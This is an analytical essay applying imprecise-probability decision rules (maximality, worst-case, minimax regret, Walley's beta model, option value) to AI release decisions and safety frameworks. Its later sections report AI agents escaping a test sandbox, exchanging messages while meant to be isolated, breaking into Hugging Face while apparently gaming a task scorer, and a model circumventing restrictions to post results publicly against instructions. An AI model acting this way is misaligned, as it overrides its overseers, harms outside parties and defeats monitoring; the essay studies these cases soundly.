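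Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to environmental damage in 2006. A society may ruin itself through polluting steps that each do negligible harm, even if all its members want the same things. In later work she argued that people judge options by category, such as "fine" or "terrible", as well as by comparing them in pairs. The self-torturer goes wrong because he ends up with something terrible when he could have had something good, and no comparison between neighbouring settings would reveal this.

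A developer that compares each model only with the previous one is in a similar position, though the analogy has a limit. In the earlier example, ten releases each add 2 points to a scale of danger, so the increases can be added up even if nobody notices them at the time. The same could be true of the self-torturer, because his pain may increase even when he can't feel the difference. Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument is most useful where there is no such scale, for example if a company wants to avoid "seriously weakening" other people's cyber defences. The company may be unable to say which release would do that, but it can still choose a stopping point before it gets there.

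### What a plan requires of a company

A plan can control releases only if the people making later decisions know what came before, so they need a record that goes back to the first release in the series. In the earlier example, three models together lose 1 for certain. If the record starts after the first release, a committee would count only the other two models, which together add between −3 and +4, depending on the probabilities, and it may approve both. A committee with the full record would see that the third release makes the series worse than releasing nothing.

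To apply Petersen's condition (b), the committee needs more than a list of approved models. It also has to know which options its predecessors turned down and what range of probabilities they used. Otherwise the committee would not notice that publishing the weights is worse than the monitored access the company withdrew a year earlier.

The plan also has to bind whoever makes the later release decisions. The people who adopt it may leave, and their successors may be under pressure to sell a finished model. Huntley and Troffaes suggest having other people carry out the plan, which is easier for a company than for an individual. The board could adopt the plan and require its own approval for any release outside it. If the executives who set the plan can also waive it, the company is back to deciding step by step.

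A good plan must also allow for new evidence. Suppose the developer must decide about A before a study establishes whether H is true, but can decide about B afterwards. The plan to release A only is worth −15 if H is true and +10 if it is false. The plan to release A, and then B only if the study confirms H, is worth −5 if H is true and +10 if it is false. The second plan is better under every probability in the set, so maximality forbids the first. Maximality now forbids all three plans it permitted before. The developer may release A or hold it, but in either case it should release B if the study confirms H and hold B if it does not.

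If the study confirms H, a developer that released A should therefore release B as well. It then has both models and a loss of 5, which is the outcome it originally planned to avoid, but it has kept to its plan, and without B it would have lost 15. A crude rule against ever ending up with less than an option rejected earlier would not help here, because every remaining option is worse than having released nothing. The committee has to compare the plans as they stood before the study, including what each plan prescribed for each possible study result.

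Nobody can list every possible finding in advance. Quinn thought that a reasonable plan remains binding if the person who made it correctly anticipated what came later, which suggests that a real surprise can justify changing it. After a surprise, the committee can ask which plans would have been permissible at the start if someone had listed this finding as a possibility, then follow the one that best matches what it has already done. A study showing that attackers already have plenty of undiscovered flaws could justify such a change, but a large customer order for release B could not, because it isn't evidence about what attackers lack.

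## Do rules that always rank the options do better?

Under maximality, a developer needs a record of the options it has turned down, because the rule often permits several options and the developer may pick a bad combination. A rule that ranks all the options might make the record unnecessary. The main candidates are expected value with a single probability, the worst-case rule and minimax regret. No developer following one of these rules would make both releases in the two-release example, but some of the rules fail in other ways.

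### Settling on one probability

Release A is worth 10 − 25p and release B is worth 25p − 15, where p is the probability that attackers mainly lack undiscovered flaws. A developer that settles on p = 0.3 releases only A, for an expected gain of 2.5. At 0.5 it withholds both models, and at 0.7 it releases only B. It never releases both, whatever p it chooses. No step it takes has an expected loss at that p, so if the value of a series is the sum of the values of its steps, a longer series can't be a certain loss either.

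A single probability also makes planning simple. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, explain that someone who updates a single probability in the standard way will still want to follow her original plan after seeing new data. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, argue more broadly that any rule that does not amount to using probabilities will sometimes violate a condition that seems reasonable for rational choice. They draw on a line of theorems that began with the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954.

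The drawback is that the developer needs a single number that its evidence doesn't support. In the earlier series of twenty releases, each release gains 1 or loses 100, and the chance of harm is between 0.1 and 3 percent. A developer that settles on 0.5 percent calculates an expected value of +9.9 for the series, but if the true figure is 3 percent, the expected value is −40.6. The calculation looks the same whether the 0.5 percent comes from years of data or from a guess. Because the developer uses the same number for every release, its errors add up over the series instead of cancelling out. If it had kept the whole range, it would have seen that the expected value could be anywhere from −40.6 to about +18.

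Averaging over the range, which might seem less arbitrary, in effect replaces the set of probabilities with a single distribution. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, discuss a proposal that has the same effect. It gives the set soft boundaries, so that some members count for more than others. They reply that some boundaries are hard, for example when a person knows that something cannot happen.

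For the two releases, the decision also depends on whether the range is written as probabilities or odds. If every p from 0.2 to 0.8 counts equally, the average is 0.5 and the developer holds both models. Written as odds, the same range runs from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1. If all the odds in that range count equally, the average probability is about 0.63 and the developer releases B. The evidence does not favour either way of averaging.

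### The worst-case rule

The worst-case rule compares only the options' lowest expected values, so the developer doesn't have to choose a number. Under this rule, a developer that looks ahead holds both models, as we saw with Elga's correction. A developer that considers each model by itself also holds both, because either release could be worth −10.

This result extends to longer series if holding is always worth exactly 0. The rule then allows a release only if its lowest expected value is at least 0, so every step is at least as good as holding under every probability in the set.

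The rule gives an answer however little the developer knows, but the answer can be odd. In Troffaes's example of six bets on a coin, the rule picks a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, even though under each probability the evidence allows, at least one other bet has a higher expected value.

A more serious problem arises when people learn something before they choose. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) shows this with Ellsberg's urn, in which one third of the marbles are red and the rest are blue or yellow. Suppose the probability of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2. Someone wins a prize if the marble drawn is yellow, and she may choose red or blue as a second winning colour. Before she chooses, she will learn whether the marble is yellow.

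| Second winning colour | Lowest chance of winning, judged in advance | Lowest chance of winning after learning "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Red | 1/2 | 2/5 |

If the marble is yellow, she wins whatever she chooses. In advance, the worst-case rule favours blue, because the marble has a known 2/3 chance of being blue or yellow. If she then learns that it is not yellow, the chance of red lies between 2/5 and 2/3 and the chance of blue between 1/3 and 3/5. The rule now favours red, so she abandons her plan. Since her choice matters only if the marble is not yellow, she could have predicted that she would abandon the plan whenever it made a difference.

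Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by imagining an opponent who picks the probability in the set that is worst for her. If the opponent must pick before the announcement, the same probability applies whichever announcement is made, but if the opponent can pick afterward, the worst probability may be different. If the set contains only one probability, the opponent has no choice and the reversal cannot happen.

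Lim and Park give the example of a drug regulator that publishes a rule for approving drugs, sees the trial data, and then rejects a drug that meets every condition. A developer with published release criteria could likewise refuse to release a model that passed its tests. The committee could be applying the same worst-case rule again after seeing the results, though outsiders might suspect bad faith.

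### Enlarging the set of probabilities

Epstein and Schneider avoid the reversal by requiring the set of probabilities to be rectangular. We can split each probability assignment into the chance of each thing the person might learn next and what she would believe after learning it. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of these parts. As *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) explains, beliefs after different findings may then come from different starting probabilities.

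The set for the urn is not rectangular. The chance of "not yellow" is between 1/2 and 5/6, and the chance of red given "not yellow" is between 2/5 and 2/3. But the two are linked, because red's overall chance is fixed at 1/3. If the chance of "not yellow" is 1/2, for example, the chance of red given "not yellow" has to be 2/3. Making the set rectangular breaks this link and allows red's overall chance to be as low as 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/5 or as high as 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/9.

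With the enlarged set, she treats the chance of red as anything from 1/5 to 5/9, although she knows it is 1/3. The lowest chance of winning with blue falls to 4/9, while the lowest chance with red stays at 1/2. She therefore plans to choose red from the start and has no reason to change her mind later. But she has given up her preference for known odds, which was a main reason for using a set of probabilities.

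Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that consistency over time can have this drawback in cases like the urn. They think their condition is more natural when people already think one step at a time, such as when someone gives a range for tomorrow's price change given today's price. They also distinguish the set of probabilities a person thinks possible from the larger set she uses to choose.

Whether a set of probabilities is rectangular also depends on what people will learn and when. A set that is rectangular for someone who will learn whether the marble is yellow may not be rectangular for someone who will learn whether it is red. A developer that changed the order of its tests might therefore have to change its set of probabilities, even though it had learned nothing new about the model.

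Rectangular sets have a practical advantage in longer planning problems. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that only these sets always let a planner find a plan's worst-case value by working backwards one step at a time. Researchers have tried other sets because rectangular ones are so conservative, but the paper also shows that an important class of these alternatives gives a plan the same worst-case value as a suitable rectangular set.

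Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, instead let the person's earlier plan affect how she updates. Under their approach, when she learns "not yellow", she could keep only the probabilities that then put the chance of red at 1/2 or less, and so carry out her plan to choose blue. This is close to resolute choice, but it changes her probabilities to fit the plan. Elga's objection to the idea that acting narrows a person's probabilities seems to apply here too, because her plan is not evidence about the marbles.

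Lim and Park propose a compromise for people who are better at predicting their data than at predicting what the data are evidence about. After testing many models, a developer may know how often models pass a test but not how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. The developer could use a single probability for each test result and the worst-case rule for the choice after each result. Its plan would then already account for its later choices, so it would have no reason to depart from the plan. For the urn, this again means choosing red from the start.

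Hill (2020) argues that the standard treatments have misstated the requirement of consistency over time, and that a better version removes the conflict.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret judges an option by how much better another option might have been. For a set of probabilities M, the regret of option f is

R(f) = max [E_p(g) − E_p(f)], over every other available option g and every p in M.

The rule picks the option with the lowest regret. Savage described the basic idea in 1951, using possible outcomes instead of sets of probabilities. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) uses the version above and proves that the option the rule picks is always permissible under maximality. A developer could therefore use the rule to choose among the options that maximality permits.

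In the two-release example, holding A has a regret of 5, because the release might be worth +5. Releasing A has a regret of 10, because it might be worth −10. The developer therefore holds A, and it holds B for the same reason.

But minimax regret can lead to a guaranteed loss over three releases. Suppose exactly one of three hypotheses is true and each has a probability of at least 0.1. Each of three models depends on a different hypothesis, and releasing it gains 3 if that hypothesis is true and loses 2 otherwise. If the hypothesis has probability pᵢ, releasing the model has an expected value of 5pᵢ − 2, which ranges from −1.5 to +2. Holding the model is worth 0, so its maximum regret is 2, while releasing has a maximum regret of 1.5. A developer who applies the rule to each model therefore releases all three and ends up with 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 whichever hypothesis is true.

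In this case minimax regret does worse than maximality, which would permit the three releases but not require them. A developer following the worst-case rule would hold back all three models, because each could be worth −1.5. A developer using minimax regret would also release nothing if it compared all eight combinations of releases at once. A developer can therefore still need a plan for the whole series, even with a rule that always ranks the options.

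It is also unclear whether minimax regret should count options that are no longer available. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) shows that the answer can make a big difference. Suppose a previous management has already released A. If only the remaining options count, holding B has a regret of 5 and releasing it has a regret of 10, so the developer holds B. If the lost options count as well, holding B has a regret of 15, because releasing B alone might have been that much better. Releasing B still has a regret of 10, so the developer releases it. Counting lost options therefore leads to the combined loss in this example, whereas under maximality it prevents that loss.

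### An option that nobody takes

Under minimax regret, adding an option that isn't chosen can also change which option is. Suppose a developer can either hold a model or release it with safeguards, and the evidence doesn't rule out any probability that defenders will put the model to use faster than attackers. Someone then proposes a rushed release without safeguards.

| Option | Value if defenders are faster | Value if attackers are faster | Regret without the rush option | Regret with the rush option |
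|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Release | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Rush | 12 | −10 | Not available | 16 |

At first, holding has the lower regret, at 5 compared with 6 for releasing. If defenders are faster, the rush option raises the best possible result from 10 to 12, which raises the regret of holding to 7. The regret of releasing stays at 6 because it comes from the case where attackers are faster. The developer now releases the model, although nobody chose to rush and the possible results of holding and releasing haven't changed.

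This violates alpha, because releasing is permissible on the long menu but not on the short one. Maximality violates only beta, so staff who want a release can help their case by leaving a better alternative off the list, but not by adding an option. Under minimax regret, they can also help their case by adding a reckless option. Removing the options that maximality forbids would not prevent this here, because maximality permits rushing, which is best if defenders are certain to be faster.

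Anderson and Zachary prove that this weakness is widespread. If an option is better than all the others in at least one scenario, adding a suitably designed extra option can make it the minimax regret choice. Britain's electricity network operator uses this rule to decide which upgrades to start. In one of their examples, a planner considering projects X, Y and Z chooses only Y. If Z is no longer available, the planner chooses both X and Y, even though Z was not going to be built anyway. By the same logic, a developer's decision about one model could depend on whether the list still includes another model that it will never release.

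They also prove that a broad class of regret-based rules can avoid this problem only by ranking options according to expected value under a single set of scenario probabilities. Comparing each option with the median option instead of the best one makes manipulation harder. The worst-case rule does not have the problem because, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes, its ranking of the existing options stays the same when options are added or removed.

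### When holding is also risky

Critics of the worst-case rule say it blocks beneficial releases. If a release is worth between −1 and +100 and holding is worth 0, the rule requires the developer to hold. Under minimax regret, the developer would release, because holding could mean missing out on 100.

Grünwald and Halpern argue that the worst-case rule is less pessimistic than many people think. Its choice often matches the best choice under a single probability that assumes as little as possible beyond the evidence. But the rule still rejects the release worth between −1 and +100 because of the single least favourable probability. The developer could reasonably accept that rejection if −1 were a catastrophe, but then +100 would be an enormous benefit on the same scale.

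The rule seems cautious here partly because holding is worth exactly 0, but in reality holding can also lead to serious harm. Without GPT-6 Cyber, for example, attackers might have found some of the Firefox flaws before OpenAI's researchers did.

We can add this danger to the two-release example without changing how much difference either release makes. Suppose that if H is false, attackers will do 25 units of damage if defenders lack release A and 15 if they have it. If H is true, this danger does not exist, but release A itself causes 15 units of damage. Compared with holding, release A therefore still loses 15 if H is true and gains 10 if H is false. For release B, the two cases are reversed.

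| Decision considered separately | Value if H | Value if not-H | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold A | 0 | −25 | −20 |
| Release A | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Hold B | −25 | 0 | −20 |
| Release B | −15 | −15 | −15 |

If the developer decides about each model separately, the worst-case rule now chooses both releases. Together they are worth −30 whether H is true or false, while holding both would be worth −25. The developer is again certain to end up 5 worse off than if it had held both, this time by following a rule that people think of as cautious.

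A developer following the rule can avoid this by including both dangers in each decision. Holding both models is then worth −25, while releasing only one could be worth as little as −35, so the developer holds both. But a real developer would have to include every danger that its other decisions might affect, even decisions it has not thought of yet. Expected value, maximality and minimax regret avoid this particular problem because they depend only on the differences between options.

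Anderson and Zachary give a similar example with two identical construction projects. In one scenario, each project costs 3. In the other, each prevents a loss of 4. If each project is considered separately, the rule approves both, because the worst-case cost is 3 for building and 4 for doing nothing. If the projects are considered together, the rule approves only one, because the worst-case cost is 6 for building both, 4 for building one and 8 for building neither. Minimax regret gives the same answers here, so deciding on projects one at a time can lead to approving too many under either rule.

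The developer may also be able to hold the model for a short time. A month's delay exposes the public to the danger of holding for only that month, and the developer can still release the model afterwards, whereas it cannot recall published weights. This is a good reason to delay if the developer expects to learn something important in that time. The reason is weaker if attackers are already exploiting flaws the model could help repair, because a later release cannot undo that damage.

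A cap on total risk has a similar difficulty. Suppose the chance of a severe attack is 6 percent if the developer holds the model and 5.5 percent if it releases it. A 5 percent cap forbids both, although the developer has to do one or the other. A cap on marginal risk would permit the release because releasing the model lowers the risk. A developer with a cap on total risk therefore also needs a rule for cases where every option exceeds it, such as choosing the option with the lowest risk.

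## How far does a run of safe releases justify the next one?

A developer that can't rank its options today may be able to rank them after a few more releases, because each release also produces evidence. OpenAI defends "iterative deployment" on this basis. It releases a system, watches how people use it, improves the safeguards, and then releases a more capable one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of progress. If AI becomes dangerous in one sudden jump, earlier releases teach little about it, and developers can only practise by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. If AI improves steadily, developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI used to hold the first view and now holds the second, under which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* gives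 a further reason, that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this worked. Staff were using a new model internally, under monitoring, for long tasks. They told it to post the results of one experiment only on Slack, the company's chat service. The model spent an hour getting around the restrictions on its environment and posted the results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions, and OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed the behaviour. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones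 they missed to be minor.

The argument holds only if the early steps have limited stakes and the lessons of one step apply to the next. Even then, a developer has to know how much evidence a run of safe releases provides that the next one will be safe.

### Twenty harmless releases

Suppose a developer has made twenty releases without severe harm, and each independently carried the same unknown risk p of causing it. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^20.

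| Risk of each release | Chance that all twenty pass without severe harm |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 35.8% |
| 13.9% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 0.08% |

Statisticians often report a 95 percent upper limit, which here is the risk per release at which a record with no harm would occur only 5 percent of the time. After twenty harmless releases, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent. That record is good evidence against a risk of 30 percent, but it hardly distinguishes 1 percent from 5 percent, because it is only 2.3 times as likely at 1 percent. The limit falls below 1 percent only after 299 harmless releases. As shown earlier, twenty releases fit under a total cap of 5 percent if each carries a risk of about 0.26 percent. It would take more than 1,100 harmless releases to bring the limit down to that level.

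A clean record is therefore weak evidence for the view that concerns about the next model are exaggerated. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised the company for leaning towards that view. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he feared that people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to act on a concern, and that the default would otherwise be to "just keep shipping". He also disputed OpenAI's account of GPT-2, saying that the company had released it incrementally and shared lessons at each step, as iterative deployment recommends.

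### Walley's imprecise beta model

Walley, who applied maximality to sets of probabilities, also proposed a way to learn from such a record without choosing one starting probability. His imprecise beta model starts from a family of opinions about the risk. Each has an initial estimate t and a weight s, which measures how many releases' worth of evidence that estimate counts for. If k out of n releases cause severe harm, the probability that the next one will do so is

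(k + st) / (n + s).

Walley fixed s but allowed every t between 0 and 1. The probability of harm next time then lies between k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s). If there has been no harm, k is 0 and the upper end is s/(n + s).

With s = 2, the upper probability of harm after twenty harmless releases is 2/22, or 9.1 percent. It falls below 1 percent only after more than 198 harmless releases. Walley suggested values of 1 or 2 for s. With s = 1, the upper probability after twenty releases is 4.8 percent, and it falls below 1 percent after more than 99. These figures are lower than the 14 percent above because they are probabilities of harm for the next release, whereas the 14 percent is a limit on the underlying risk.

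If the twenty-first release causes severe harm, the model's range for the next release rises from 0–9.1 percent to 4.3–13 percent. Twenty harmless releases are weak evidence about a longer future, because under the model the probability of at least one severe harm in the next twenty could still be anything from 0 to 74 percent.

The lower end of the range stays at 0 however long the clean record is. In an example where each release gains 1 if all goes well and loses 100 if it leads to severe harm, releasing is better than holding if the probability of harm is below about 1 percent. The range includes such probabilities from the start, so maximality permits the first release as well as the twenty-first. A clean record can change only whether holding is permissible, and in this example holding becomes impermissible after 201 harmless releases.

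A cap on the risk of each release has the opposite problem. Suppose a developer sets the cap at 5 percent and applies it to the highest probability in the set. Before any releases, that probability is 100 percent, so the cap forbids the first one. The cap would permit a release after 38 harmless ones, but the developer can never make those 38. To start, the developer needs other evidence, such as tests or comparisons with older technology.

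### Priors that never learn

The developer learns nothing if s can take any value as well, so that the set contains every possible starting opinion (a prior), even though this might seem more modest. Under one prior in that set, the estimated risk is 50 percent and has the weight of a million releases. Twenty harmless releases lower that estimate only to 49.999 percent. However long the record is, some priors have so much weight that it barely changes them, so the range stays at 0 to 100 percent, which philosophers call inertia.

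Walley's model avoids inertia because s is fixed, but the evidence does not determine s, so the developer has to decide in advance how quickly to learn. A developer who chooses a very high s will learn almost nothing about the next release from past ones, which would be reasonable if the next model were very different. Choosing a low s partly means assuming that the releases are comparable.

### When evidence widens the range

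New evidence can also widen a set of probabilities, whatever the evidence turns out to be, which is called dilation. Suppose a developer has two copies of a model, tossed a coin to decide which would get extra safeguards, and then lost the label. The chance that copy 1 is the protected one is exactly one half. Releasing copy 1 gains 10 if it is protected and loses 8 if it isn't, so the expected value of releasing it is +1.

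Before deciding, the developer can run a free test with an unusual request that one copy will refuse and the other will answer. But nobody knows whether the safeguards cause the refusal or prevent it, and the evidence is consistent with any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 that the protected copy is the one that refuses. So whether copy 1 refuses or answers, the chance that it is protected could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The expected value of releasing it, which was exactly +1 before the test, could then be anything from −4.4 to +6.4.

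A developer following the worst-case rule would release copy 1 without the test but withhold it after either test result. If it foresees this, it will sacrifice up to 1 point to avoid a free test. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that nobody who maximises expected value under a single probability has a reason to do this.

Some philosophers take this as an argument against sets of probabilities. Bradley and Steele respond in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016) by favouring decision rules that permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to avoid it. Maximality does not require the developer to avoid the test here, because the developer may still release copy 1 after either result. A developer that compares whole plans does better still. Releasing copy 1 regardless of the result is worth +1, and holding it regardless is worth 0, so maximality forbids the second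 plan.

The wider range seems reasonable. The developer could rely on the figure of one half because a coin toss had produced it, but the test result ties the label to a question on which the evidence is thin. So a developer shouldn't expect more testing always to narrow its range, especially if it doesn't understand what the results indicate.

### Are the releases comparable?

Every figure for the clean record depends on the twenty releases carrying the same risk. But a developer usually releases a model because it can do more than the last one. Suppose the risk of severe harm starts at 0.01 percent and doubles with each release. The first ten releases then have a 90 percent chance of all passing without severe harm, but the eleventh carries a risk of 10.2 percent. Ten safe releases would therefore provide almost no evidence about the risk of the eleventh.

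OpenAI concedes part of this, describing insights from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future systems. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from their predecessors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced the first model the company had classed as having critical cyber capabilities. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Safe releases of models without these abilities are poor evidence about the risk of releasing this one.

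One response is to count only the releases that resemble the next one. If only five of the twenty do, the upper probability with s = 2 rises from 9.1 to 28.6 percent. The developer should also leave out releases that are too recent for harm to have appeared, since building a biological weapon, for example, can take years. If only twelve of the twenty releases have been out long enough, the upper probability is 14.3 percent.

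Tests before release can fill some of this gap, but they only show what a model did under test conditions. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that tests give a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. Developers try to avoid the mines they can detect and sometimes work on better detectors, but they make few allowances for mines that nobody can yet detect. Twenty safe steps are little evidence that there are no such mines ahead, particularly if the ground there is different.

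### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were working on cybersecurity tasks in an environment that was supposed to isolate them. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI never intended to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day.

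Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been kept separate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at finding out how an automated scorer would grade their tasks, many of which were impossible. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on one week of activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they reported that, apart from what they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

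Before July, a record that counted only severe harm to outsiders would probably have looked clean, but there had been several warnings. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June responders traced an alert from a monitoring tool to a test of the same kind, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's staff made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

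A developer could learn more from its record if it counted near misses like these. Suppose three of twenty test runs had one. With s = 2, the probability of a near miss in the next run is between 13.6 and 22.7 percent. If between 1 and 10 percent of near misses turn into severe harm, the probability of severe harm is between 0.14 and 2.3 percent. This range is narrower than the 0–9.1 percent from the clean record alone, and it excludes 0. But the developer needs evidence for the 1 to 10 percent figure, and the estimate leaves out any severe harm that occurs without a near miss first.

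The incident also casts doubt on the assumption that early steps have limited stakes. The agents did their damage during internal testing, before even the limited-access stage, so a count of harmless releases would leave the incident out.

OpenAI had based its precautions on where it thought the danger lay. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had focused its monitoring on the work it "considered the highest-risk", meaning internal use of its leading models and their main training runs, and did not monitor all runs in which models used tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the monitoring did not cover the tests in question, and estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the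 Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Business Today described the incident as making OpenAI realise that its safety assumptions had not been strong enough.

The incident is weaker evidence about OpenAI's products, which have more safeguards. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. But that figure is OpenAI's own, and it applies only while the developer controls how the model runs, because someone who downloads published weights can leave those safeguards out.

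### What waiting is worth

A developer that holds a release can still decide to release later, which a one-time comparison of releasing and holding ignores. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why this matters when a step cannot be undone and more information is coming. Only someone who has waited can use that information to decide whether to take the step. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

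Suppose publishing a model's weights gains 10 if the model is safe and loses 15 if it is harmful. A study will show which it is in six months, and waiting for the result loses 1 because the benefits are delayed. The developer could also offer hosted access now and withdraw it if the study finds harm, which would limit the loss to 3. Let p be the probability that the model is harmful, and suppose the evidence is consistent with any p from 0.2 to 0.8.

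| Choice now | Value if safe | Value if harmful | Range of expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | +10 | −15 | −10 to +5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the study, then publish if safe | +9 | −1 | +1 to +7 |
| Offer hosted access, withdraw it if harmful | +10 | −3 | −0.4 to +7.4 |

If the developer compares only publishing and never releasing, maximality permits both. But waiting is better than publishing by 15p − 1, which is at least 2 for every p in the range, and it is also better than never releasing, so maximality forbids both once waiting is an option. Hosted access is also better than publishing for every p in the range, but the developer can't rank it against waiting, because hosted access is better if p is below one third and worse if p is above.

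The problem remains even with a single probability. At p = 0.3, publishing has an expected value of +2.5, so a one-step comparison with never releasing favours it, but waiting is worth +6.

An imperfect study can still justify waiting. Suppose it never raises a false alarm but recognises only some harmful models. If it would recognise more than a third of them, waiting is better than publishing now under every probability. If it would recognise only a quarter, publishing now becomes permissible again, because it is slightly better than waiting when p is 0.2. If no result would change the developer's decision, the study gives no reason to wait. A developer that keeps postponing a release should be able to say what it expects to learn.

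OpenAI's response to the events of that summer is an example of choosing a costly delay. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones and improved its safeguards. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had "incurred great cost" and that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone.

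The example also assumed that the study would produce results even if no one used the model. OpenAI argues for iterative deployment on the grounds that some information comes only from use. If so, the developer learns less by holding the model back, and waiting loses much of its value. But this supports hosted access rather than publishing the weights, because with hosted access the developer can learn how people use the model and still act on what it learns.

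Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo its effects, and stopping a model's internal use does not either. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results to a public contest on GitHub, the company quickly closed the post, but six later record-setting entries cited the method.

A clean record from hosted models is also weak evidence about published weights. A developer publishing weights for the first time has no comparable releases to count. Some of its hosted models may have avoided severe harm only because it corrected or withdrew them in time. OpenAI says that anyone considering sharing the weights of increasingly capable models should take into account how a malicious party could modify them. Twenty hosted releases provide little evidence about that, because their users could not alter the weights.

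## How do AI developers decide on each release, and do their rules limit the total risk?

Developers consider more than a clean record before a release. Most leading developers have also published a safety framework, a policy that specifies which capabilities require which safeguards and when the company will stop. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first ones in late 2023. Thirteen organisations had one by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

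The frameworks deal with a few catastrophic dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares its members' policies in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) and reports growing agreement on three: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own against people's intentions.

### From a capability test to a decision

Analysts often work backwards from a catastrophe. They might imagine an attack with a biological weapon, list the steps an attacker would have to complete, and identify which abilities of an AI model would help at each step. These abilities define a capability threshold. Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology. The developer then tests its models for these abilities, typically during training, before deployment and afterwards, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

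If a model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. If the risk is still too high, the developer withholds the model or stops training it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, the company does not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the company needs such safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

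This procedure lets a company act without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But that probability still matters when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such estimates are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers often come from expert opinion instead of historical data. Amazon's standard, that safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risk, is as vague as OpenAI's. Each standard works like a risk cap at an unstated level, so a company could apply it more loosely to its tenth model than to its first without changing the policy's wording.

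Companies sometimes handle doubt about a model's abilities by assuming the worst. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had established whether the model needed them, according to Williams and colleagues. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. This approach resembles the worst-case rule, but the companies used it only to decide which safeguards a model needs. They still had to judge whether those safeguards were good enough.

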